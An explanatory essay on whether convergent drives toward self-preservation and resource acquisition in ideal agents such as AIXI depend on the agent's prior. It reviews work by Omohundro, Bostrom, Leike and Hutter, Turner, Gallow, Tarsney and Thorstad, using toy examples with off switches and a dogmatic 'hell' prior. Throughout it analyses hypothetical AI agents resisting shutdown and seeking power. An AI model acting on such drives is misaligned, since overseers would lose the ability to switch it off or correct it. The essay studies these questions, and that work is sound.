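# Do convergent drives in ideal agents depend on the prior?

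## The ideal agent, its prior and the predicted drives

An ideal agent is a mathematical model of a decision-maker with unlimited computing power. It starts with beliefs, called a prior, about which world it might be in, revises them as observations arrive, and takes whichever action it expects to turn out best. The standard model of this kind is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI's behaviour depends heavily on its prior. If the choice of prior can make an ideal agent do almost anything, it is unclear whether anyone can still predict that it will protect itself and gather resources.

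In *The Basic AI Drives*, published in conference proceedings in February 2008, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this idea instrumental convergence. Survival and resources help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue both. These shared tendencies are known as convergent drives, but "drive" doesn't imply a felt urge. Bostrom compares them to filing a tax return, which most people have good reason to do even though nobody has a drive to do it.

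The theory of AIXI developed separately. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter combined decision theory with a general theory of prediction. He called the result "parameterless" and argued that it was the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. He followed the paper with a book in 2005. Leike and Hutter (2015) withdrew many of these claims in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. The prior is a free parameter, and they proved that a suitable choice of it makes AIXI follow almost any policy, as long as the policy's expected reward stays above a negligible level.

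*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) summarises convergent goals and the AIXI framework in neighbouring sections, but the two are harder to reconcile than their placement suggests. Omohundro and Bostrom ask which behaviour stays the same when the agent's goal varies. Leike and Hutter instead vary the prior while keeping the goal fixed, and find that hardly any behaviour has to stay the same.

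### Actions, rewards and value

AIXI is a reinforcement learning agent, which means that it learns from a numerical reward. At each discrete time step, it takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far.

Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor movements and data packets sent over a network, and its observations come from cameras and other sensors. The reward might come from a human supervisor, or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached some goal. Final goals enter the model through the reward. AIXI always maximises reward, so what it ends up pursuing depends on what earns the reward.

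A policy is a rule that specifies which action to take after each possible history, including histories that never occur. An environment takes a history and an action and returns a probability for every possible next observation and reward. In this theory, most of an environment's workings can be hidden from the agent, and the environment can contain traps, which are situations the agent cannot leave and in which reward stays low. The agent is outside the environment and affects it only through its actions. Leike calls this the dualistic model and notes that it suits a chess program but fits a real-world agent badly, since the machinery that computes such an agent's decisions is part of the world.

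The agent also needs a way to compare futures. A sum of rewards over an endless future can be infinite, so the theory attaches a discount weight γ to each time step and requires the weights to have a finite total. The value of a policy in an environment is then its expected discounted future reward, divided by the total weight so that it lies between 0 and 1:

V = expected value of (γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + γ₃r₃ + …) / (γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₃ + …)

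Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. A value of 1 means full reward at every step with nonzero weight, and a value of 0 means no reward at any of them. In geometric discounting, the most common scheme, each weight is a fixed fraction of the one before. If the fraction is 0.9, the next 29 steps have about 95 per cent of the total weight, and the agent is nearly indifferent to anything later. A finite lifetime is the special case in which the weights drop to zero after some step. Discounting therefore determines how much the agent values a long future, and so affects how much it can gain from staying in existence.

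### The universal mixture and AIXI

AIXI does not know its environment, so Hutter has it assign a weight to, roughly speaking, every environment that a computer program could simulate. A universal prior is any such assignment in which every environment ν in the class has a weight w(ν) greater than zero and the weights add up to at most 1. The weights must be greater than zero because no amount of evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero.

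To predict, the agent averages over all the environments according to their weights. The result is the universal mixture, written ξ:

ξ = Σ w(ν) · ν

Given a sequence of actions, the probability of a run of observations and rewards under ξ is the weighted average of its probabilities under the individual environments.

The usual weights are w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment ν, the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. Each extra bit halves an environment's prior weight, so ten extra bits reduce it to about a thousandth. This is a numerical form of Ockham's razor, the preference for simple explanations.

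However, program length depends on the programming language, so K is defined only relative to a reference machine. This is a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can simulate every other. Different reference machines give different program lengths and therefore different weights, so choosing a machine is one way of choosing a prior. For example, if a machine is built to run some bizarre environment from a three-bit program, that environment counts as simple and gets a large weight.

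AIXI is the policy with the highest value under ξ. No computer can run it, and Leike recommends reading it as an abstract description of a very capable learning agent, without the details of learning and computation, rather than as a plan for building one. Reaching a given history never changes what AIXI had already planned to do there. The prior, the discount weights and a rule for breaking ties therefore fix AIXI's response to every possible history before the first observation arrives, and experience only determines which of those responses it uses.

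### What the agent learns from its own actions

*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI's learning as the elimination of programs that have become inconsistent with the history. That is the whole story for deterministic environments. Where an environment gives only probabilities, Bayes' rule shifts its weight by degrees:

new weight of ν = old weight of ν × (probability ν gave to what happened) / (probability ξ gave to what happened)

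A toy example with two environments illustrates this rule. An agent has two buttons. The left button always yields a reward of 0.5 in both environments. The right button yields a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 in the rich environment and 0.2 in the poor one, and otherwise yields 0. Suppose the agent starts with a weight of 0.5 on each environment, presses right and gets a 1. This result had a probability of 0.8 in the rich environment and 0.5 under the mixture, so the weight of the rich environment rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.8. A second 1 would raise it to about 0.94, while a 0 on the second press would return it to 0.5.

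Pressing left does not change the agent's weights on the two environments. In both, the reward of 0.5 has probability 1, so the ratio in Bayes' rule is 1. Even a million left presses would give the agent no evidence about the right button.

Whether the agent ever tries the right button depends on its prior. At even odds it will, because the first press has an expected reward of 0.5, the same as pressing left, and may reveal something better. If the starting odds are instead 16 to 1 against the rich environment, a press on the right has an expected reward of only about 0.24. With geometric discounting at 0.9, the next step carries a tenth of the total weight. Even if one press revealed the environment for certain and the agent chose the better button from then on, the value of trying would be at most 0.49, while pressing left forever has a value of 0.5. The agent therefore presses left, learns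 nothing, and makes the same choice at every later step. If it is in the rich environment, it loses an average of 0.3 per step for as long as it runs, even though it makes no mistake in its reasoning.

This agent's beliefs about the left button are on-policy, meaning that they concern actions it takes, and they are correct. Its beliefs about the right button are off-policy, meaning that they concern actions it does not take. It expects an average reward of 0.24 from the right button, when the true average is 0.8, and it never corrects this error.

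The same asymmetry holds for AIXI, which weighs infinitely many environments instead of two. Leike proves that if the true environment is in the class, the value that a Bayesian agent expects from the policy it follows converges, with probability 1, to that policy's true value. The theorem does not cover any other policy. The agent may underrate a better policy and therefore never collect the evidence that would correct the error.

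### Why the reference machine matters more for acting than for predicting

Before 2015, it was reasonable not to worry much about the choice of reference machine. AIXI extends Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of pure prediction, in which that choice does limited harm because of the invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity, K. Any two universal machines can run each other's programs by putting a fixed-length interpreter in front of them. If c is the length in bits of the longer interpreter, the two machines' values of K for any object differ by at most c.

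Suppose the task is to predict, bit by bit, a sequence whose shortest program is K bits long.

1. The mixture gives the true sequence a starting weight of 2^(−K), so the probability it assigns to the bits seen so far can never fall below 2^(−K).
2. The predictor always guesses the bit that the mixture rates as more likely. When a guess is wrong, the bit that did appear had a probability of at most one half, so every error cuts the running probability at least in half.
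3. A number that starts at 1 and must stay at or above 2^(−K) can halve at most K times. The predictor therefore makes at most K errors over the whole infinite sequence.

A change of machine adds at most c to this bound. If the shortest program has 1,000 bits and the interpreter has 500, the bound rises from 1,000 errors to 1,500, and the predictor makes no more errors after that. The constant can be large, and Leike points out that this rules out any guarantee over a finite period that holds for all machines. Prediction still succeeds in the long run, even with a terrible choice of machine.

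The argument relies on a predictor seeing the next bit whatever it guessed, so that every error reduces the weight of the wrong hypotheses. This doesn't carry over to an agent, whose choices determine which data it receives. In the button example, moving from even odds to 16 to 1 corresponds to adding four bits to the program for the rich environment. Those four bits raise a predictor's error bound by four, but they lead the agent never to try the right button, and there is no limit to how many steps the resulting loss affects.

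Leike and Hutter state the general result that "there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI." In their account, this is because an agent that discounts the future has to start collecting reward early, while it still knows little and relies on its prior. Acting on the prior does not produce enough exploration to correct it, so they argue that AIXI can retain the prior's bias indefinitely.

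## What convergence arguments assume about an agent's beliefs

Convergence arguments go from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. For survival and resources, the reasoning is as follows.

1. The agent maximises expected utility. It attaches a number, its utility, to every possible outcome, averages these numbers using the probabilities it assigns, and takes the action with the highest average.
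2. Survival and resources would help to achieve most final goals.
3. The belief premise: the agent believes that survival and resources would help to achieve its own goal.
4. An agent with almost any final goal is therefore likely to protect itself and gather resources.

AIXI maximises expected utility in this sense, with discounted reward as its utility and probabilities from the universal mixture ξ. Whether survival and resources are useful is a fact about the world, but the world affects such an agent's choices only through the probabilities the agent assigns. Suppose a chess robot's off switch ends its games for good, but the robot believes the switch starts a tournament. The robot will press the switch because it wants to play chess. The convergence argument therefore needs a premise about the agent's beliefs, which most statements of the argument leave out.

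### The belief premise in Omohundro and Bostrom

In the abstract of *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro starts from systems that seek goals and come to approximate rational economic behaviour, and sets no condition on what they believe. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he argues that if the goal is to play good chess, and being turned off means playing no chess, then the player should try to stay on. This premise describes what the switch does, but what the player tries to do depends on what it believes the switch does. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website, reasons the same way about resources, saying that a chess robot would benefit from money for chess books and tutors and will therefore develop subgoals to acquire more.

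Beliefs do enter Omohundro's work at an earlier stage. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a lecture based on the 2008 paper, Omohundro (2009) uses the expected utility theorem from economics. According to this theorem, an agent that nobody can exploit must behave as if it maximised expected utility under some utility function and some subjective probability distribution, updated by Bayes' rule. Exploiting an agent means making it lose resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. The theorem requires the agent's probabilities to be consistent with one another but not correct, so a robot that is wrong about its off switch can still satisfy it. The talk's later argument for self-protection does not use the subjective probabilities. Omohundro concludes that a robot will act strongly to prevent anyone from turning it off, because it would then play no more chess.

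Bostrom comes closer to stating the belief premise. He claims that achieving certain instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The situations he discusses differ mostly in outward circumstances. For example, an agent may lack the technology that makes gathering resources worthwhile, or its rivals may already hold everything within reach. He doesn't say whether two agents in the same circumstances but with different beliefs are in different situations. If they are, the range has to include unusual beliefs too, and he gives no argument that it does.

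Bostrom argues that intelligent agents will tend to pursue what is useful to them because, other things equal, a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise the true instrumental reasons for its actions. He describes intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, but whether AIXI fits that description depends on what "skill at prediction" means. If it means being right about the result of every available action, then an intelligent agent satisfies the belief premise by definition, but AIXI can fall short of intelligence without making any mistake in its reasoning. If it means drawing the best conclusions from a prior and the evidence so far, AIXI is as skilled as any agent could be, but may still be wrong about actions it never takes. Bostrom argues at length that intelligence doesn't determine an agent's final goals, but he doesn't ask how far it determines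 the agent's prior.

He does raise one case in a footnote. A superintelligent agent may think it quite likely that it lives in a simulation run by another superintelligence, and its instrumental reasons would then depend on its guesses about the simulation. For example, if it thought the simulators delete greedy programs, it would have a reason not to gather resources.

### What the formal versions vary

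Mathematical versions of the argument have to specify what the agent knows. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) proves theorems about an agent that harvests resources from the regions of a simple universe. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner and colleagues, 2021) counts reward functions in a known environment, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) reconstructs Turner and colleagues' model in detail. Two later philosophy papers, *Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow) and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025), work with arbitrary preferences over outcomes.

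| Work | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | The utility of each region's possible states | How actions change regions and resources, which the agent gets right |
| Turner and colleagues | The reward attached to each state | Which action leads to which state, which the agent gets right |
| Gallow | The agent's desires | The available acts and the agent's credences, or degrees of belief, about their results |
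| Tarsney | The utility of each final outcome | A decision tree with a probability on every chance event |

All four vary the goal and hold the agent's beliefs fixed.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares write in their introduction that a system that always takes the action it predicts will lead to the most paperclips has an incentive to preserve itself, assuming it predicts that its destruction would mean fewer paperclips. Their model doesn't need this assumption about the agent's predictions, because the agent simply takes the best strategy available. The model's universe consists of separate regions, and at each step the agent chooses an action in every region. Some actions require resources and some produce them. The agent's utility is the sum of the utilities of the regions' final states.

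The main theorem concerns a region whose state makes no difference to the agent's utility. Every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region if the agent can do so without a lasting loss of resources, as with solar panels that generate at least the energy used to make them, and if the extracted resources allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could reach without them. This remains true if the agent cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there. In a toy universe made of bits, the agent gets one unit of energy by destroying a bit and uses one unit to flip a bit to the value it prefers. If enough bits elsewhere still need flipping, it destroys all the bits in a region it doesn't care about, or all but one.

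An agent that believed destroying bits used energy would leave the region alone. The model cannot represent such an agent, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge this when they compare the ability to maximise expected utility with near-omniscience. The comparison holds for their model but not for expected utility maximisation in general, since AIXI maximises expected utility under ξ without knowing which environment it is in. In their model, an agent dies by losing every action that has any effect, a treatment of death they describe as crude.

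In the model of Turner and colleagues, as Thorstad presents it, each action moves the agent from one state to another, and the agent collects the reward attached to the state it is in. They define the power of a state s by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the reward functions it might have:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (highest value attainable from s − reward at s)

Here γ is the fixed geometric discount factor, so each step's weight is γ times the previous step's, and value is the discounted sum of rewards without the rescaling to between 0 and 1. Subtracting the reward at s leaves out what the agent gets for already being there, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. The only uncertainty in this formula is about rewards. Calculating the highest attainable value requires the correct map of which actions lead where.

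Turner and colleagues then shuffle the rewards among the states and count how often each action is optimal. Suppose two actions lead into separate parts of the environment, and one part contains a copy of all the futures available in the other once the states are renamed. The action leading into the part with the copy is then optimal under at least as many shufflings as the other action. Shutdown leads only to itself, so it has a single future, and almost any other part of the environment contains a copy of it. In their example, an agent can enter a room on the left, a slightly more flexible room on the right, or shut down. By their count, entering the right-hand room is optimal under at least as many shufflings as entering the left-hand one, which is optimal under at least as many as shutting down.

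### A proof that survival is the likelier choice

Tarsney makes weaker assumptions about goals. He describes a choice as a finite tree that branches at decisions and at chance events. Each plan for moving through the tree gives a lottery, which assigns a probability to each final outcome. He then imagines that a random process sets the agent's utilities. The process favours no outcome over another, gives every region of possible utilities some probability, and almost never makes all outcomes equally good. The agent breaks ties between options at random.

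His simplest result compares two positions the agent could move into, one "wide" and one "narrow". If the wide position offers every lottery the narrow one does and at least one more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the wide position.

No goal can make the narrow position strictly better, because every lottery available there is also available in the wide position. The rest of the proof shows that some goals make the wide position strictly better. Because the agent can randomise between plans, the lotteries in the narrow position form a solid shape with no dents or holes, and the extra lottery is a point outside it. A flat plane can separate such a shape from an outside point. Expected utility is a weighted sum of probabilities, so each utility function corresponds to a direction in the space of lotteries. The direction perpendicular to the plane, towards the extra lottery's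 side, gives a utility function that ranks this lottery above everything in the narrow position. A small enough change in the utilities preserves this strict ranking, so a neighbourhood of goals favours the wide position, and the random process gives that neighbourhood positive probability.

Let p be the total probability of goals that strictly favour the wide position. All other goals produce a tie, which the agent breaks evenly, so it chooses the wide position with probability

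p + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2 + p/2

which is more than one half.

To apply this to survival, Tarsney treats death as a position with one lottery, which is whatever happens in the world without the agent. A surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, and can usually get others too, so survival is the wide position. Suppose that death leads to one outcome for certain, and that a survivor can either let that outcome happen or bring about any of three others. If no two outcomes tie in utility, one of the other three is best for three quarters of random goals. So p is 3/4, and the agent chooses survival with probability 7/8.

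Tarsney also has a stronger result for the case where the narrow position's lotteries lie strictly inside the wide position's, so that the survivor can improve on death in every direction. In that case, almost every random agent chooses survival. He applies this result to money, energy and computing power, since these might raise an agent's chances whatever its goal. But he admits that treating any resource as useful for every goal requires considerable idealisation.

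The survival argument assumes that a surviving agent can, by doing nothing, produce the same lottery over outcomes as its death would. In Tarsney's trees, each chance event has a single probability, which is both the real chance and the agent's belief. If the two differ, the agent chooses according to the tree it believes in. An agent that believes captors will torment it for as long as it runs won't see doing nothing as equivalent to being dead, so it won't believe that survival gives it every lottery available through death. The theorem still holds for this agent, but it applies to the positions the agent thinks it is choosing between.

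### Random desires and fixed credences

Gallow separates the agent's beliefs from its goals more explicitly. His agent, Sia, has a desire function, which assigns a number to every way the world might turn out. Her credences are how likely she thinks each of these worlds is if she performs a given act. Whoever sets up the decision specifies the available acts and her credences, and only her desires are unknown.

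His Proposition 1 is that if two acts A and B differ in their expected consequences, infinitely many desires make A the more rational choice and infinitely many make B the more rational choice. Since the two acts differ, there is some set X of worlds that A makes more probable than B does. Give every world in X a utility of x and every other world a lower utility of y. The advantage of A over B is then

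(x − y) × (probability of X under A − probability of X under B)

Both factors are positive, so the result favours A. Infinitely many such pairs of numbers exist, and the same construction with A and B swapped favours B. Gallow doesn't think this refutes instrumental convergence, which is about what most desires favour, not what all desires favour.

Changing an agent's beliefs while keeping its desires fixed can produce the same reversal. If an agent prefers act A to act B, then swapping its credences about the outcomes of the two acts makes it prefer B to A by the same margin. So for every set of beliefs that leads an agent to choose survival over shutdown, there is another set, with these credences swapped, that leads it to choose shutdown.

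If both kinds of belief were equally likely, nobody could predict either choice. Gallow assumes this sort of even-handedness about goals, taking Sia's desires to be no more likely to favour one world than another. But decisions in his framework include Sia's credences, and he writes that he knows of "no natural way to parameterise the space of all possible decisions", and so no natural way to spread probabilities over them. The same difficulty affects any claim about what most priors would lead an agent to do. Even-handedness is also harder to justify for beliefs than for final goals, because evidence bears on beliefs. An agent that has watched other robots stop when someone pressed their switches has a reason to expect that pressing its own switch would stop it too.

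### Would the drives follow even from true beliefs?

Gallow finds that random desires make some kinds of choice more likely than others, but create no general bias towards survival or resources. Sia, his example of an ideal agent with random desires, tends to keep her present desires. She also tends to choose acts that leave less to chance and acts that may lead to more choices later.

Sia's tendency to choose acts that leave less to chance depends directly on her credences. Suppose that the utilities of worlds follow a normal distribution. The spread of an act's expected utility across possible desires is then proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities, which is 1 for an act with one certain result and 1/2 for an act with four equally likely results. Acts that leave less to chance therefore have a wider spread, so they are more often the best option and more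 often the worst. This matters only when there are three or more acts, because Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two. Gallow remarks that if Sia is a very novel and disruptive agent, protecting her life may leave more to chance than ending it. Because an agent's credences determine how much an act leaves to chance, two agents in the same world could have opposite tendencies.

He uses Russian roulette to show that a tendency towards further choices differs from a tendency to survive. Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives the round, she faces the same choice again. Most of the plans she could adopt involve playing at least once, so, other things equal, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

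Tarsney finds a bias towards survival and Gallow does not, but the two results are consistent. Tarsney assumes that an agent that survives can still bring about the outcome its death would have produced. Gallow counts the choices of the agent, Sia, as part of each world because she may care about them, so a world in which she chose shutdown can't also result from her staying on. Survival then never allows every outcome that death does, and Tarsney's simplest result doesn't apply. Whether it applies to a real agent depends on whether the agent could value survival for its own sake. Gallow seems right that someone entirely ignorant of the agent's goals can't rule this out.

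Thorstad argues that we can't infer that agents will pursue something just because it would be useful to them. He splits Bostrom's thesis into Goal Realization, which says that certain things would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals, and Goal Pursuit, which says that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He adds that the fear of machines disempowering humanity requires more than Goal Pursuit, since the agents would have to seek power to a catastrophic degree. His objection concerns an agent's other values, but false beliefs can also keep an agent from pursuing something useful, as when an agent that cares only about money doesn't rob a bank because it wrongly believes the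 bank is empty.

Thorstad also questions whether counting reward functions tells us much about any particular agent. Suppose an agent assigns a reward of 3 to being shut down and at most 2 to anything else. Most ways of shuffling these numbers would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent maximises the values it has. The shufflings matter only if its training could easily have produced them. Thorstad also replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent harmlessly counts sheep and which it can never leave. If the network is big enough, the theorem of Turner and colleagues favours entering it. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much alike, but then counting states is no longer a good reason to expect the agent to avoid an ordinary shutdown either.

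Tarsney offers a partial defence. Gallow objected that if power means the ability to achieve one's ends without giving anything up, then its usefulness is true by definition and uninteresting. Tarsney replies that he defines power by the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, without reference to its ends. His results also imply that some agents will make sacrifices to gain power. When one position improves on another in every direction, an agent with almost any goal will risk a bad outcome to reach it, if the risk is small enough.

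He concedes that such rankings are often unavailable. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and must choose between two positions. In the veto position, it can rule out one outcome and then faces equal chances of the other three. In the boost position, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, with 1/6 left for each of the others. An agent that finds three outcomes perfect and one worthless prefers the veto, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and three worthless prefers the boost, which gives it 1/2 rather than 1/3. Nobody can tell which position a random agent is more likely to choose without knowing more about where its goals come from.

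Tarsney considers the prediction most informative for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to want such power, unless its prospects are already very good or the attempt would set back its goals too much. Here too, the agent has to believe that it has a good chance of gaining that power.

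### An off switch with true and swapped labels

A small example shows how much the prediction depends on what we assume about the agent's beliefs. An agent faces two buttons. The OFF button shuts it down permanently. The ON button keeps it running and lets it carry out one of three projects. This gives four possible outcomes, and the agent's utility for each is an independent random number between 0 and 1.

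An agent with true beliefs presses OFF only if being off is the best of the four outcomes for it. This has probability 1/4, so the agent presses ON with probability 3/4. For example, an agent that values being off at 0.2 and the three projects at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 presses ON and carries out the project it values at 0.9.

If we swap the labels in the agent's beliefs and change nothing else, the agent is certain that OFF leads to the projects and ON leads to shutdown. It presses OFF expecting 0.9, shuts down, and gets 0.2. Three quarters of random agents also press OFF and shut down. The remaining quarter, which would rather be off, press ON and keep running. The swap cuts the survival rate from 75 per cent to 25 per cent, although the goals and the machinery are unchanged and each agent chooses correctly by its own beliefs.

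More projects sharpen the contrast. With 99 instead of three, 99 per cent of agents with true beliefs stay on, and 99 per cent of those with swapped beliefs shut themselves down. More useful options make it easier to predict what the agent will try to do, but its beliefs determine which button it presses.

The convergence in this example comes from the further choices behind one of the buttons. If the agent had four buttons, one for each outcome, it would press OFF a quarter of the time. If its beliefs swapped OFF with one of the projects, it would still press OFF a quarter of the time, but the agents shutting down would be those that wanted the project. Gallow proves a general minimum probability for each act in one-off choices of this kind. With four acts, Sia has at least a 1/8 probability of choosing any given one, however uncertain its results.

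Less than complete certainty can have the same effect. Let q be the probability the agent gives to the labels being right, m the utility of its best project and f the utility of being off. The advantage of pressing ON is then

[qm + (1 − q)f] − [qf + (1 − q)m] = (2q − 1)(m − f)

An agent with q = 0.51 therefore presses the same button as one with true beliefs, and an agent with q = 0.49 presses the same button as one with fully swapped beliefs.

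Tarsney counts information among the things that most goals make worth having, but this may not protect agents from such errors, because an agent calculates the value of information from its own probabilities. If the agent with the project worth 0.9 sets q at 0.1, it expects 0.83 from pressing OFF and would expect 0.9 if it could check the wiring first, so checking is worth 0.07 to it. The value of checking falls to 0 if the agent sets q at 0.

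An agent that knows which button is which can still be wrong about what lies behind ON. Suppose it gives some probability to a trap there, where it can do nothing and every outcome is worth 0. The agent that rates being off at 0.2 and its best project at 0.9 still presses ON if it thinks the probability of a trap is below about 0.78. An agent that rates its best project the same but being off at 0.8 shuts itself down once that probability exceeds about 0.11. A dogmatic prior gives AIXI beliefs of this kind, with a trap behind every departure from a chosen policy.

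## How a dogmatic prior makes an agent follow almost any policy

Stuart Armstrong illustrated Leike and Hutter's result with an agent that is in one of two worlds, Heaven or Hell. At every step the agent outputs either 0 or 1. A 0 earns a small reward in both worlds, say 0.01. In Heaven a 1 always earns the full reward of 1, but in Hell the first 1 ends all reward.

Suppose the agent's prior makes Hell more than 100 times as likely as Heaven. Outputting 0 forever has a value of 0.01. Outputting 1 leads to reward only in Heaven, which has a probability below 1/101, so the value of outputting 1 is below 0.01. The agent therefore outputs 0. Because it gets the same reward for a 0 in both worlds, the reward gives it no evidence about which one it is in. If it is in Heaven, it gets a hundredth of the available reward for as long as it runs.

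This agent never tests its belief about what a 1 would do, because that belief makes trying a 1 seem too dangerous. The example falls short of what Leike and Hutter proved. AIXI considers far more than two worlds, and if a 0 earned anything other than 0.01, it would rule out both Heaven and Hell and turn to other hypotheses. It also isn't obvious that the agent is behaving badly, since anyone who really faced those odds might be wise never to try a 1.

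A reader of the example suggested a version that avoids both problems. The agent's prior puts a small weight ε on an ordinary universal prior and the rest on a new Hell. As long as the agent outputs the sentence "I am stupid", this Hell assigns every observation and reward the same probability as the ordinary prior does. After any other output, the reward is zero forever. While the agent keeps repeating the sentence, no experience can be evidence against this Hell. The agent may therefore go on repeating it even in a world that contains no hell and offers large rewards for saying something else. Leike and Hutter use the same construction, with any computable policy in place of the sentence.

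### The environment behind the threat

Leike and Hutter prove in Theorem 7 that for any computable policy π (one that a program can carry out), any universal mixture ξ, and any number ε greater than 0, there is another universal mixture, ξ′, that makes π's next action the only optimal one in certain histories. These are the histories in which the agent has followed π so far and the value of continuing with π, calculated under ξ, is greater than ε. Because no other action is optimal under ξ′ in these histories, no rule for breaking ties can lead the agent to depart from π.

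The proof depends on an environment ν with two rules:

- While every action so far has agreed with π, ν gives each possible observation and reward the same probability as ξ does.
- From the first action that departs from π, ν gives a blank observation and a reward of 0 at every step, including the step of the departure. Leike and Hutter call this "hell".

This environment is already in AIXI's class. The class contains every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and ξ is one of them, provided a program can approximate its prior weights in the same way. Combining that program with one that computes π gives a program for ν. Every universal prior therefore gives ν some positive weight, and the dogmatic prior gives it a great deal more:

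ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

Every environment keeps at least a fraction ε/2 of its old weight, so all the weights remain positive. For ε up to 1, they also sum to at most 1. The definition of a universal mixture requires only these two properties. If ε is 0.01, ν gets an extra weight of 0.5, and every environment keeps at least 1/200 of its old weight.

### Why no evidence counts against it

Let h be a history in which the agent has followed π. Up to that point ν has copied ξ, so the two give h the same probability: ν(h) = ξ(h). By Bayes' rule, the share of the agent's belief that belongs to ν is

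½ν(h) / [½ν(h) + (ε/2)ξ(h)] = 1/(1 + ε)

The history cancels out of the share, so with ε = 0.01 it is about 0.9901 both before the first step and after a million steps along π.

The agent keeps learning. The weights inside ξ shift in the usual way as observations arrive, and ν copies the resulting predictions. While it follows π, a dogmatic AIXI predicts exactly as well as AIXI with the original mixture would. It can predict everything that happens to it very well and still assign 99 per cent probability to a hell that does not exist.

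To see what the agent does, let v be the value of continuing with π under ξ. Following π is worth v in both parts of the mixture, because ν and ξ agree there. Departing is worth 0 in ν, and under ξ it is worth at most 1, since no value can be higher. For ε = 0.01, this gives:

| Part of the mixture | Share of belief | Value of following π | Highest possible value of departing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ν | 0.9901 | v | 0 |
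| ξ | 0.0099 | v | 1 |
| Both together | 1 | v | 0.0099 |

In general, departing from π has value at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. If v is greater than ε, following π is strictly better, which proves the theorem.

Suppose π always pulls the left of two levers. The left lever pays 0.02 per step on average, and the right lever always pays 1. Once the agent has learned what the left lever pays, it values staying with it at about 0.02 and switching at no more than 0.0099, so it keeps pulling the left lever and forgoes 98 per cent of the reward. A single pull of the right lever would reduce the weight of ν to zero, because ν gives zero probability to any positive reward after a departure from π. Forcing the agent to make that pull could therefore free it, although forced exploration has its own dangers.

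The two-button agent in the first section avoided the better option because it thought that option probably gave low reward. The dogmatic agent will not touch the other lever even if it believes that, if there is no hell, the lever gives the maximum reward at every step.

### How low the value has to fall

The condition on v applies to the reward the agent expects, not the reward it has received. Leike and Hutter explain that AIXI deviates from π only when it expects so little reward from following π that it has almost nothing to lose. If the environment gives no reward for following π, the agent's expected reward will eventually fall that low.

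In many cases the agent can keep following the policy even when v is below ε. The bound in the table assumes that departing from the policy would earn the maximum if there were no hell. If the agent expects only u from the best departure under ξ, it follows the policy whenever v is greater than uε/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01 and u = 0.5, it does so for any v above about 0.005.

A smaller ε makes it harder to drive the agent away from π. At ε = 0.001, anyone trying to do so by withholding reward would have to keep the agent's expected reward below about a thousandth of the maximum. If a full reward turned up at random once in 500 steps on average, an agent that had learned this rate would value π at 0.002, which is above ε, and would keep following it.

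Leike and Hutter apply the theorem to a task in which the agent predicts a sequence of bits and receives a reward of 1 for each correct guess. If π gets every third bit right, its average reward is 1/3, well above any small ε. AIXI with the dogmatic prior for π also gets only a third of the bits right, so random guessing would do better. In a bandit problem, where each action is like pulling one arm of a slot machine, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI keep pulling any arm with a positive expected reward. In environments with several states, it can make AIXI keep repeating any loop that gives some reward.

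### Copying any policy for a limited time

Theorem 7 uses a fixed ε and doesn't cover what the agent does once v falls too low. Leike and Hutter's Corollary 8 addresses this by letting ε depend on the policy. For any computable policy π and any margin δ greater than 0, there is a universal mixture under which AIXI's value, measured from the start, is within δ of π's value. This holds in every environment, including those that no program could simulate.

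1. Choose a number of steps k large enough that the discount weights after step k make up less than δ of the total. With geometric discounting at 0.9 and δ = 0.01, 44 steps are enough.
2. There are finitely many actions, observations and rewards, so there are finitely many histories of up to k steps. After each of them π has a positive value under ξ, because ξ always leaves some chance of future reward. One of these values is the smallest, and ε can be set below it.
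3. By Theorem 7, AIXI now copies π exactly for the first k steps. Whatever it does later changes its value by less than δ.

Corollary 9 covers agents with a finite lifetime of m steps, which give no weight to anything later. For any policy, there is a universal mixture under which only that policy's actions are optimal throughout the agent's life. The policy no longer has to be computable, because a program can store its responses to every history within those m steps in a finite table.

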